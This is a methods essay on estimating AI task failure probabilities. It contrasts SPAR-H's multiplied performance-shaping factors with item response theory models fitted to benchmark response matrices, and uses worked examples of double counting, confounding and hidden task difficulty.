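# Item response theory and latent difficulty models as alternatives to multiplying AI condition factors

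## Background: base error rates, condition factors and benchmark results

Human reliability analysis is the branch of risk analysis that estimates how often people fail at tasks. Much of it comes from the nuclear industry, where analysts had failure rates for pumps and valves and needed a comparable number for control room operators. That number is the human error probability, the chance that a person will get a task wrong in a single attempt. In most methods, the analyst starts with a base error probability for the type of task and adjusts it for conditions such as a shortage of time or confusing instructions, usually by multiplying it by one number per condition.

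These two steps can also produce failure probabilities for AI systems. But bad conditions tend to occur together, and on hard tasks, so separate multipliers may count the same difficulty more than once. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, instead explains each right or wrong answer by the respondent's ability and the question's difficulty. A condition can enter the model as a change in difficulty.

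### The product rule

The two steps are easiest to see in SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. SPAR-H divides work into diagnosis, which covers all the thinking from reading instruments to deciding what to do, and action, such as pressing a button or turning a dial. The base error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces both numbers to older work. The diagnosis figure is the median error rate that THERP, a 1983 handbook of operator error rates, gives for a control-room diagnosis within 30 minutes. The action figure matches a 1975 estimate of how often an operator activates a switch by mistake.

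The conditions that raise or lower these rates go by the name of performance-shaping factors. Each has several levels, and each level carries a condition factor, meaning the number by which the analyst multiplies the base probability when that condition is present. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, put the calculation in one line, the product rule:

P(failure) = P(base) × F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ

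SPAR-H has eight performance-shaping factors. The table gives the condition factors that Boring and Blackman list for diagnosis in a plant at power. A condition at its normal level has a factor of 1, so it does not change the error rate.

| Performance-shaping factor | Levels that raise the failure probability | Levels that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | barely adequate 10; inadequate: failure certain | extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 |
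| Stress and stressors | high 2; extreme 5 | none |
| Complexity | moderate 2; high 5 | obvious diagnosis 0.1 |
| Experience and training | low 10 | high 0.5 |
| Procedures | poor 5; incomplete 20; not available 50 | diagnostic 0.5 |
| Ergonomics and interface | poor 10; missing or misleading 50 | good 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | degraded 5; unfit: failure certain | none |
| Work processes | poor 2 | good 0.8 |

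For a crew that must diagnose a fault under high stress with poor written procedures, the product rule gives an error probability of 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.10, ten times the base rate. If the crew must also carry out the remedy under the same two conditions, the error probability for the action is 0.001 × 2 × 5 = 0.01, and the analyst adds the two for a total of about 0.11.

The condition factors are less precise than they look when multiplied together. The factor of 2 for high stress comes directly from THERP's figure for skilled workers, but for poor procedures the nearest THERP entry implies a factor of about 3, while SPAR-H uses 5. THERP had no figures for conditions that improve performance, so the developers of SPAR-H set those factors by expert judgment.

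### What the rule takes for granted

The product rule requires performance-shaping factors to be separate causes of failure, but in practice they overlap. Whaley and colleagues point out that stress often results from limited time, high complexity, poor procedures or poor training, which all have their own condition factors. If the crew in the example is under stress mainly because its procedures are bad, the 2 and the 5 partly count the same cause, and this double counting makes the product too large. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to identify the primary driver and count a second condition only if it is a driver in its own right. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the correction to the analyst's judgment.

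The rule also requires each condition to have the same effect whatever the other conditions are. For example, high stress has to double the failure probability whether the procedures are good or bad. Boring and Blackman concede that the underlying data may not behave this way, and that the performance-shaping factors may not be independent of each other. These are different problems, although the literature uses the word "independence" for both. Two conditions can have constant effects and still tend to occur together. This doesn't invalidate the formula, but it biases the condition factors when someone estimates each one separately from data in which both conditions were usually present, because each estimate then includes part of the other condition's effect.

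Finally, nothing in the formula keeps the product below 1. If the crew in the example also has a poor interface, with a factor of 10, the result is 0.01 × 2 × 5 × 10 = 1.0, which means certain failure. If the task is also moderately complex, with a factor of 2, the result is 2, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H has an adjustment formula that brings such results back under 1, but the need for it suggests that simple multiplication is wrong when many conditions are bad.

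### Where the multiplication comes from

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, adds the effects of most conditions before it multiplies. The analyst subtracts 1 from each condition factor, sums the results, adds 1, and multiplies the base probability by the total. With SPAR-H's numbers for stress and procedures, the multiplier is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and the failure probability is 0.06, compared with 0.10 under the product rule. Including the poor interface raises these probabilities to 0.15 and 1.0. The choice between adding and multiplying can therefore matter more than the exact value of any one condition factor.

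The Commission asked Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for such choices. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) compared six existing methods in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*. They also read earlier research on combined conditions and approached nine developers and researchers of such methods, eight of whom agreed to an interview.

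Four of the six methods multiply condition factors. A fifth multiplies probabilities along the branches of decision trees and adds the results. The sixth, SLIM, has experts rate a task on each condition and takes a weighted sum of the ratings. This sum determines the logarithm of the error probability, so a one-point rise in a rating always multiplies the probability by the same amount. In that respect SLIM is also a product rule, although Baweja and colleagues class it as the additive exception. SLIM also has a safeguard that the other methods lack, which requires experts to merge two conditions if their ratings on them are too highly correlated.

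In interviews, the developers generally acknowledged that they had no strong mathematical justification for multiplying factors. They had followed a convention that goes back to THERP, and some liked that a product gives higher and so more cautious numbers. Several knew that their methods could produce probabilities above 1 but were not much troubled, since a user can still conclude from such a result that the situation is bad and needs fixing. That attitude is reasonable when the aim is to find weak points in a control room, but less so when the number has to go into a larger risk calculation.

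All but one of the interviewees believed that the performance-shaping factors are interdependent and can worsen or sometimes soften each other's effects. Most methods still treat the factors as independent, because the developers saw no clear way to model the connections and wanted to keep the methods simple. Most of the interviewees built these methods, so the interviews are good evidence of how the rule came about, but eight interviews cannot settle how people actually fail.

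The experimental evidence weakly favors adding the effects of conditions over multiplying them. Baweja and colleagues found mixed results across studies of combined conditions, such as heat and noise, but the effects were generally additive, and two conditions together very rarely did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Most of these studies covers only one or two conditions at a time, so they provide limited support for a formula meant to handle eight. One developer recalled data in which several conditions together had a greater effect than their sum. Adding does not guarantee a valid probability either. When Baweja and colleagues simulated the IDHEAS formula, the result exceeded 1 in about 1% to nearly 50% of scenarios, depending on the type of cognitive failure. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada,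 2022) later examined how correlation between the SPAR-H factors affects their multipliers.

Baweja and colleagues hold that independent factors call for addition and that interacting ones may call for multiplication, yet SPAR-H multiplies its factors and treats them as independent. The two positions differ over the scale used to measure an effect, which determines whether two factors interact. In the worked example, high stress alone raises the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.02, an increase of one percentage point. With poor procedures already present, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.10, an increase of five points. Stress doubles the probability in both cases, so the two factors interact when effects are measured in percentage points but not when they are measured as ratios.

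### Carrying the rule over to AI

Suppose an analyst wants the probability that an AI system fails at a task such as extracting a figure from a company's accounts. Three conditions might make failure more likely: a long input (hundreds of pages instead of the usual one or two), a missing tool (no way to run a calculation or search the task requires), and an unfamiliar format (a file layout rarely seen in training). For illustration only, let the base failure probability be 0.02 and the condition factors 3, 4 and 2. When all three conditions are present, multiplying the base rate by the factors gives 0.02 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 0.48. On a somewhat harder task with a base rate of 0.05, the same factors give 1.2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

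These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss people who work alongside AI. They note that, even for studying these people, the values in existing methods were not set with AI in mind, and that the ideal within this kind of method would be to create new task types and context factors. The existing values are even less suited to failures of the AI system itself. *Probability Priors*, part of an online framework for the risks of delegating work to AI, offers counterparts of SPAR-H's base rates in the form of starting failure probabilities for four types of component, from ordinary deterministic code to AI agents. Users update these probabilities as they observe a track record.

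Other researchers have borrowed ideas from reliability engineering without using the multipliers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on nuclear risk assessment and other safety-critical fields. Its measures of reliability include how much performance changes when an input is reworded without changing its meaning, and how much it degrades as operating conditions vary. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure, under a stated profile of use. They estimate it using a statistical model with separate levels for domains and subdomains. There does not seem to be a table of AI condition factors in general use that documents a source for each entry, like the one Boring and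 Blackman compiled for SPAR-H. For now, multiplying condition factors for AI is best regarded as a proposal based on an analogy with human reliability analysis.

In one respect, the effects of conditions may be easier to estimate for AI systems than for nuclear operators. Operators rarely face a real emergency, and nobody can put the same crew through the same emergency a thousand times with its memory wiped in between. Researchers can do something close to this with an AI system. They already run many systems on the same large sets of tasks, which gives them data for estimating these effects.

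### Odds, logits and the response matrix

Item response models work on the logit scale, unlike the product rule. If p is the probability of failure, the odds of failure are p/(1 − p), the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding. The logit is the natural logarithm of these odds.

| Probability of failure | Odds of failure | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
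| 0.10 | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |

Odds can take any positive value and logits any value at all, and both always convert back to a probability between 0 and 1. To convert odds to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds. Multiplying the odds by a number adds that number's logarithm to the logit. For small probabilities, this gives nearly the same result as the product rule. Tripling the odds takes a failure probability of 0.02 to 0.058, while tripling the probability itself gives 0.06. At a failure probability of 0.5, tripling the odds gives 0.75, while tripling the probability gives an impossible 1.5. The logit of success is the logit of failure with its sign reversed, so the model is the same whether an analyst tracks success or failure.

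The data come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each task or question is called an item. The results form a response matrix, a table with one row per AI system and one column per item, where each cell holds a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The invented example below has three systems and four items. Two of the items have a long input, and one of those also lacks a tool.

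| System | Item 1 (no bad condition) | Item 2 (no bad condition) | Item 3 (long input) | Item 4 (long input, missing tool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark's headline score is the average of a row, which is 75% for A, 50% for B and 25% for C. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that such descriptive statistics give limited insight into how a model will behave in real use. A row average also leaves out the differences between columns, so it doesn't show which items were hard or what conditions they came with.

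Condition factors calculated from this matrix count the three failures on item 4 twice. The systems fail 4 of 6 attempts with a long input and 2 of 6 without, so the factor for a long input is 2. They fail 3 of 3 attempts with the tool missing and 3 of 9 with it present, so the factor for a missing tool is 3. The base rate, from the items with neither condition, is 1/3. The product rule then predicts an impossible failure probability of 1/3 × 2 × 3 = 2 for item 4. The systems fail one of three attempts on item 3, which has a long input and all its tools. This matches the base rate, so a long input alone does not raise the failure rate in this matrix.

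Comparing items 3 and 4 would fix that error, but it would not show that the missing tool caused the failures on item 4. Item 4 might be so hard that all three systems would have failed it even with every tool in place. An item response model places each system's ability and each item's difficulty on the logit scale, and an extended version lets recorded conditions shift those positions. The question is how much of the double counting such a model removes, what it leaves in place, and whether its failure probabilities are good enough for a risk analysis.

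## What double counting is, and three ways it arises

Double counting means counting one cause of failure in several condition factors. It can arise in three ways. Two conditions may be different names for the same cause (overlapping definitions). They may be separate causes whose factors were estimated from tasks where both were usually present (confounded estimates). Or they may have no effect of their own and only tend to occur in hard tasks (hidden difficulty). Each error needs a different remedy, and the remedy for one can make another worse.

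### Overlapping definitions

Suppose a list of conditions for an AI system includes both "long document" and "high token count", where tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes. These are two labels for one condition. If that condition triples the failure probability, a base rate of 2% should rise to 6%, but an analyst who applies a factor for each label gets 0.02 × 3 × 3 = 18%. The analyst has to merge the labels, because almost no long documents have a low token count and more data will therefore not separate the two effects.

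The lists in human reliability analysis overlap in less obvious ways. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, examined six of the eight SPAR-H factors and found that time pressure falls under two factors. The main manual puts it under stress, while another SPAR-H guideline counts a perceived need to hurry under available time. An analyst can therefore multiply a rushed operator's error probability by 10 for barely adequate time and again by 2 for high stress. They cite an earlier finding that analysts' ratings of these two factors correlate at 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action, and suggest that the overlap may explain the correlation. A real shortage of time also causes stress, so the overlap may not be the whole explanation.

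Written procedures have a similar problem. In SPAR-H, the procedures factor covers their quality and availability, while the work processes factor covers whether the crew uses them. A crew that has no procedure cannot use one, so an analyst might apply the factor of 50 for a missing procedure, the factor of 5 for poor work processes during an action, or both. The base error rate for an action is 0.001, so these choices give error probabilities of 0.05, 0.005 and 0.25.

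The remedy is to rewrite the definitions. Laumann and Rasmussen would move time pressure into available time and put everything about procedures into one factor. They would also narrow stress to "threat stress", the fear of physical or psychological harm, because the other factors already cover the remaining sources of stress.

Clearer definitions remove one source of double counting, but clearly defined conditions can still occur together. In *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, Groth (2009) asks that every observation fit into exactly one category, and distinguishes this from independence, since two clearly defined categories can still influence each other. The work led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to drop more than 50 detailed descriptors from its database of human errors because they were vague or overlapped.

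### Confounded estimates

Now suppose the two conditions are separate causes of failure. A system attempts 1,000 tasks, some with a long input (condition A) and some with a missing tool (condition B). A long input doubles the failure probability and a missing tool triples it, whether or not the other condition is present. The product rule is exactly right for these tasks, but the two conditions usually occur together.

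| Conditions | Tasks | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Long input only (A) | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Missing tool only (B) | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Both | 400 | 48 | 12% |

An analyst who looks at one condition at a time compares all the tasks with a long input to all the tasks without one. The system fails 52 of the 500 tasks with a long input (10.4%) and 14 of the 500 without (2.8%), so the factor for long input is 3.71. It fails 54 of the 500 tasks with a missing tool (10.8%) and 12 of the 500 with all their tools (2.4%), so the factor for a missing tool is 4.5. For a task with both conditions, the product rule predicts a failure rate of 0.02 × 3.71 × 4.5, or 33%, but the true rate is 12%.

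The factor for a long input is too high because 80% of the tasks with a long input also lack a tool, compared with 20% of the tasks with a short one. This difference would multiply the failure rate by about 1.86 even if input length had no effect, so it raises the factor from its true value of 2 to 3.71. Similarly, the factor for a missing tool is its true value of 3 multiplied by 1.5, because tasks that lack a tool more often have long inputs. Multiplying the two factors therefore counts each cause once through its own factor and again, in part, through the other.

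To repair this, the analyst has to estimate both factors jointly, which means comparing tasks that differ in one condition and agree on the other. Among tasks with all their tools, a long input raises the failure rate from 2% to 4%. Among tasks with a missing tool, it raises the rate from 6% to 12%. The factor is 2 both times, and the same kind of comparison gives 3 for a missing tool. The product is now 0.02 × 2 × 3 = 0.12, which is correct. With more conditions, a regression does the same job:

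ln P(failure) = b₀ + b₁ × (long input) + b₂ × (missing tool)

Each condition is coded 1 when present and 0 when absent. For the table above, the fitted coefficients are the logarithms of 0.02, 2 and 3. The analyst recorded every variable on the right-hand side, so the repair needs no latent variable, which is a quantity that a model has to infer because nobody observes it directly.

Separating the two effects does require enough tasks with only one of the conditions. The table has 100 tasks with only a long input, and the system fails 4 of them. With so few failures, a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1% to 10%, so the factor is much less certain than the round number makes it look. If every task had either both conditions or neither, nobody could separate the two effects. The best solution is a crossed design, which means running the same tasks under every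 combination of conditions.

Confounding also arises when one condition causes the other, as when bad procedures lead to stress. Joint estimation removes the double counting, but the factor for procedures then covers only the damage that bad procedures do at a given level of stress. Fixing the procedures would help more than this factor implies, because it would also reduce stress.

### Hidden difficulty

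Conditions can also be associated with failure without causing it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 tasks are easy, with a failure probability of 2%, and the other 500 are hard, with a failure probability of 30%. A long input and a missing tool each occur on 20% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones. Within each group, the two conditions occur independently and neither affects the outcome. For example, a multinational company's accounts may be long and require software that the system lacks, but the task is hard because the same figure appears under several definitions.

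| Conditions | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 320 | 20 | 12.4 | 3.65% |
| Long input only (A) | 80 | 80 | 25.6 | 16% |
| Missing tool only (B) | 80 | 80 | 25.6 | 16% |
| Both | 20 | 320 | 96.4 | 28% |

To avoid confounding, an analyst might exclude tasks with both conditions and compare tasks with only a long input to tasks with neither. The failure rate rises from 3.65% with neither to 16% with a long input, a factor of 4.39. A missing tool has the same factor. For tasks with both conditions, the product rule predicts a failure rate of 0.0365 × 4.39 × 4.39 = 70%, but the actual rate is 28%. No task in this population has a failure probability above 30%, so the prediction is more than twice the rate for even the hardest tasks.

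The cruder comparison, between all tasks with a long input and all tasks without one, gives failure rates of 24.4% and 7.6%. That is a factor of 3.21, which leads to a prediction of 38%. The careful comparison corrected the confounded estimates, but here it makes the prediction worse.

The failure rate in each row depends only on the share of hard tasks, which is 6% with neither condition, 50% with one and 94% with both. Each added condition raises this share by 44 percentage points and the failure rate by about 12 points. The product rule expresses the first increase in the failure rate as a factor of 4.39 and then applies that factor again for the second condition, although hard tasks cannot make up more than 100% of any row.

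An analyst cannot fix this with data on only the two conditions and the outcomes. An interaction term of 0.40, which scales the product down when both conditions are present, would reproduce the 28%. But the same four failure rates would also occur if all tasks were equally hard, each condition really multiplied the failure probability by 4.39, and their effects partly overlapped when both were present. A table of only conditions and outcomes looks the same for both populations, so no analysis of it can tell them apart.

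The two populations would respond differently to a safety measure. Suppose a developer supplies the missing tool for the 340 tasks that have both conditions. If the conditions were real causes, the failure rate would fall from 28% to 16%. Under hidden difficulty, it would stay at 28%, because 320 of the 340 tasks would still be hard. In the confounded example, supplying the tool would cut the failure rate on tasks with both conditions from 12% to 4%.

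The table also fails when the mix of tasks changes. If a company deploys the system where every input is long and the tool is never available, but only half the tasks are hard, the table predicts a failure rate of 28%. The actual rate would be 16%, the average of 2% and 30%.

A record of which tasks are hard would solve the problem. The failure rate is 2% on easy tasks and 30% on hard tasks, with or without a long input, so the condition factor is 1 in both groups. Running the same tasks with and without the tool would also show that the tool makes no difference. Most benchmark results include neither a record of task difficulty nor a comparison on the same tasks.

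### Adjusting the factors for correlation

The SPAR-H adjustment formula applies when three or more conditions are bad. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (2004), in *The SPAR H human reliability analysis method*, offer it as a way to reduce double counting of influences that the factors share. If F is the product of the condition factors, the formula is:

P(failure) = P(base) × F / (P(base) × (F − 1) + 1)

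This amounts to multiplying the odds of failure, rather than the probability, by F. The reduction is the same whether the conditions overlap completely or not at all. In the confounded example, it would lower the prediction from 33% to 25%, which is still twice the true rate. In the hidden-difficulty example, it would lower the prediction from 70% to 42%.

Later researchers tried to base the reduction on how strongly the conditions are correlated. Takao and colleagues assume that a published factor N for one condition already includes part of the effect of a second condition that tends to accompany it. They split N into a corrected factor x for the first condition and a typical factor y for its companion:

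x × y = N, where y = 1 + ρ × (x − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two conditions. If ρ is 0, the companion factor y stays at its normal value of 1 and x equals N. If ρ is 1, x and y both equal the square root of N. For stress and complexity in SPAR-H, Takao and colleagues use a correlation of 0.588, which reduces a factor of 5 to 2.59 and a factor of 2 to 1.53. For a diagnosis under extreme stress and high complexity, the product of the two factors falls from 25 to 6.7, and the error probability falls from 0.25 to 0.067.

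This repair addresses confounded estimates, and it works fairly well on the example above, where the correlation between a long input and a missing tool is 0.6. The formula reduces the factors from 3.71 and 4.5 to 2.18 and 2.43, compared with true values of 2 and 3. It reduces the prediction for both conditions together from 33% to 10.6%, close to the true 12%. The formula is less useful under hidden difficulty, where it reduces each condition's factor from 3.21 to 2.23, but the correct value is 1.

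The repair also assumes that the original factors came from situations in which the other condition was often present. Nobody can check this for SPAR-H because, as Takao and colleagues note, the origin of the THERP data behind its factors is unclear. If a factor was right for its condition alone, the correction makes it too small.

The correlations are uncertain too. The figure of 0.588 comes from Park, Jung and Kim (2019), in *Inter-relationships between performance shaping factors for human reliability analysis*, who reviewed 222 reports of unplanned shutdowns and safety-system activations at Korean nuclear plants. They found operator errors in 64 of these events and recorded which SPAR-H factors had contributed. Their published counts reproduce the correlations only if the calculation also includes the events without operator errors, as rows in which no factor contributed. Including those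 rows makes the factors look more closely related than they are among the errors. Among the 64 errors alone, the correlation between stress and complexity would be only slightly lower, at about 0.52, but the correlation between procedures and experience would fall from 0.646 to about 0.12. Most of the correlation between procedures and experience therefore comes from pooling events with and without errors, much as pooling easy and hard tasks links the two conditions in the hidden-difficulty example.

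Su, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Dependent Performance Shaping Factors in SPAR-H*, use correlations from 89 reports of human error at Chinese nuclear plants. In these reports, procedures and experience have a slightly negative correlation of −0.162. Su and colleagues give each factor a weight w between 0 and 1, which is lower the more strongly the factor correlates with the other seven. They then move the factor toward 1:

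corrected factor = w × original factor + (1 − w)

In their worked example, a crew fails to restore a reactor's cooling system. The weights reduce the factor for high stress from 2 to 1.84 and the factor for a poor interface from 10 to 9.65. The total error probability falls by about 8%, from 0.05125 to 0.04726.

The weights have two weaknesses. Su and colleagues ignore the sign of a correlation, so they reduce the factors for stress and a poor interface partly because these two tend not to occur together. They also scale the weights so that the most independent factor always has a weight of 1. If all eight factors correlated with each other at 0.9, each would have a weight of 1, and the method would correct nothing, even though double counting should be worst in that case.

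### Grouping the conditions by factor analysis

An analyst can combine correlated conditions into one score instead of shrinking each factor separately. To find which conditions to combine, the analyst can use factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many variables by a few unobserved ones.

Park and colleagues tested this idea in a nuclear plant simulator, where six crews each worked through six emergency scenarios. The researchers set or measured six conditions and used factor analysis to sort five of them into two groups. The first group contained workload, situation awareness (how well the operators understood what was happening) and the number of extra steps needed to operate the computer displays. The second contained experience and available time. The researchers calculated a score for each group and used the two scores to predict the crews' error rates. The predictions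 correlated with the observed rates at 0.53, compared with 0.085 for the product of the SPAR-H factors.

The comparison is unfair to the product rule. Park and colleagues fitted their equation to the same 36 runs they used to judge it, while the SPAR-H factors were fixed in advance. Their equation also used workload and situation awareness measured in the runs, whereas the SPAR-H product used only experience, complexity and available time. The low correlation for SPAR-H still counts against it, but double counting is only one possible reason. The factors could also have been wrong for these crews.

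Groth applied factor analysis to records of 158 human failures in nuclear plants. Each record listed which of nine groups of conditions had been inadequate. The analysis produced four patterns, which Groth calls error contexts. The strongest combines poor training, poor teamwork, heavy workload and complexity. Another combines a poor organizational culture and poor attitudes with adequate knowledge, which Groth links to experienced staff who become careless.

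Groth proposes that the conditions in a context raise the probability of error by more than they would if each acted alone, and does not present these contexts as a correction for double counting. The data cannot establish this effect because they contain only failures. Suppose the base error probability is 1% and a context is present in 40% of failures. If it is also present in 40% of successes, it does not change the error probability. If it is present in only 4% of successes, Bayes' theorem gives an error probability of about 9% when the context is present. Groth acknowledges this gap and leaves these probabilities to expert judgment until there are better data on successes.

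Factor analysis helps most when definitions overlap, because it combines two labels for the same cause into one score that counts once. When estimates are confounded, it can also combine conditions that have separate effects. In the confounded example, a long input and a missing tool would probably share a score, which would hide the separate effects of 2 and 3 that joint estimation recovers. Correlations alone cannot show which situation applies. Groth lists overlapping definitions, a causal link and a common cause among the possible explanations for a high correlation, and Park and colleagues agree that factor analysis cannot explain why conditions occur together.

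Hidden difficulty is a common cause of this kind, but these scores for an unobserved variable come from the conditions alone. In the hidden-difficulty example, all 160 tasks with only a long input would get the same score, although half are easy and half are hard. To tell those tasks apart, an analyst needs information about the tasks themselves, such as how often other systems fail on them. Item response models use this information to estimate difficulty.

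## Ability and difficulty: the item response models

An item response model estimates each task's difficulty and each system's ability from the response matrix, which records which systems passed which tasks. The difficulty and ability estimates depend on each other, so a program fits them together. The four standard models all convert the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty into a probability of success. They differ in how many other task properties they include.

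The simplest model dates from 1960, when the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a book on intelligence and attainment tests. Allan Birnbaum described models with more item parameters in a 1968 volume by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, and Lord's own book on practical testing problems followed in 1980. The earliest machine learning work on these models cited in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is a 2016 paper by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues. By 2021, researchers were using the models to re-examine leaderboards of language systems.

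### The Rasch model

The Rasch model, also known as the one-parameter logistic or 1PL model, gives each system an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The logit of success is θ − b, the system's ability minus the item's difficulty. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a logit of 0 and succeeds half the time. If the ability is 2 and the difficulty is 0.5, the logit is 1.5 and the success probability is 82%. On an item of difficulty 3, the same system has a logit of −1 and succeeds 27% of the time.

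Under this model, the odds of failure are e^b × e^(−θ). This is also a product rule, with one factor for the item and one for the system, but it multiplies odds instead of probabilities. In the earlier hidden-difficulty example, the system failed 2% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, so the hard tasks are 3.04 units more difficult than the easy ones.

The item's factor is the same for every system, so it cancels when two systems are compared. Suppose system A succeeds 90% of the time on an item and system B 75%. Their odds are 9 and 3, so A's odds are three times B's. Under the Rasch model, this ratio must be the same on every item. If B succeeds 50% of the time on a harder item, A must succeed 75% of the time.

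Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, points out that researchers can test such a requirement on AI systems, because running the same item repeatedly gives a direct estimate of each success probability. If A succeeded only 60% of the time on the harder item, and the gap were too large to be chance, the Rasch model would be wrong for these systems and items.

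### Why the scale has no natural zero

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty does not change any difference θ − b, so the predicted probabilities also stay the same. The two sets of numbers therefore fit any data equally well. Statisticians say that only the difference is identified. To get definite values, the software must use a convention, such as setting the average ability or the average difficulty to zero.

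A difficulty of 1.5 therefore can't be interpreted by itself. If zero is the average ability of the systems in the data, the item is hard for those systems but may be easy for systems released a year later. Two benchmarks fitted separately each have their own zero, and their difficulties are comparable only if something links them, such as a set of systems that took both. Ratios are meaningless too, so a system with an ability of 2 is not twice as able as one with an ability of 1. Stanford AIMS Lab compares the scale to degrees Celsius, where 20° is not twice as hot as 10°.

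None of this affects the failure probability, which depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. But it means an analyst can't combine a difficulty from a published table with an ability from another source.

### Discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that success rises equally steeply with ability on every item. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, drops this assumption and gives each item a discrimination a:

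P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty is still the ability at which a system succeeds half the time. The discrimination sets how fast the probability of success changes around that ability. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both extremes. A word problem about the exchange rate between lire and dollars has a discrimination of 2.62, so one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by almost 14. A question asking for the most plausible next sentence in a short story has a discrimination of 0.004. Weak and strong systems do about equally well on it, presumably because more than one ending is plausible.

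With the extra parameter, which of two items is harder can also depend on the system's ability. Suppose item X has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5, and item Y has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. A system with an ability of −1 succeeds 38% of the time on X and 5% of the time on Y. A system with an ability of 2 succeeds 73% of the time on X and 95% of the time on Y. Item Y is therefore harder for the weak system but easier for the strong one, even though its difficulty parameter is higher. To find which of two tasks is riskier for a given system, an analyst should compare the failure probabilities at that system's ability, not the difficulty parameters.

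Discrimination also affects the estimate of ability. Under the Rasch model, two systems that answer the same number of questions correctly on the same test get the same ability, whichever questions those were. When items differ in discrimination, a correct answer to a highly discriminating item counts for more. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a model that includes discrimination to compare two language models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and estimates their abilities at 1.2 and 0.6. The first did better on the hard items, which were also the more discriminating ones.

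The 2PL needs a convention for the unit of the scale as well as for its zero, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The usual convention is to give the abilities a standard deviation of 1, so the size of one unit depends on which systems are in the data.

### Guessing and ceilings

On a multiple-choice question with four options, even a hopeless system succeeds about a quarter of the time. The three-parameter logistic model, or 3PL, adds a lower limit c on the success probability, known as the guessing parameter:

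P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With c = 0.25, a system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. The name "guessing" is too narrow, because the parameter reflects anything that lets weak systems succeed. Zhou and colleagues estimate it at 0.75 for a multiple-choice question about the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, far above chance. The question is publicly available online, so they suspect that the systems had seen it in training.

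The four-parameter logistic model, or 4PL, adds an upper asymptote d, the highest success probability the item allows:

P(success) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If d is 0.95, even an infinitely able system fails 5% of the time. One possible cause is defective items, such as ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) searched nine benchmarks for such items using the statistical patterns that a Rasch model implies. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid, and the types of defect included a grader marking "$7.00" wrong because the key was "7".

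The table gives the success probability under each model for systems at different distances from the item's difficulty. The discrimination is 2 in every model except Rasch, the guessing parameter is 0.25 in the models that have one, and the upper asymptote of the 4PL is 0.95.

| Ability minus difficulty | Rasch | 2PL | 3PL | 4PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 33.9% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
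| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 94.8% |

In the first three rows, the 3PL and the 4PL differ by less than five percentage points. In the last row, the failure probability is about 0.2% under the 3PL and 5.2% under the 4PL, so the choice between them matters most for rare failures.

### Which version fits AI benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all four models to eight safety benchmarks, using responses from up to 192 language models to about 5,000 items. Most items are harmful requests, and the right response is usually to refuse, so "ability" here means a tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards, whether or not that takes skill.

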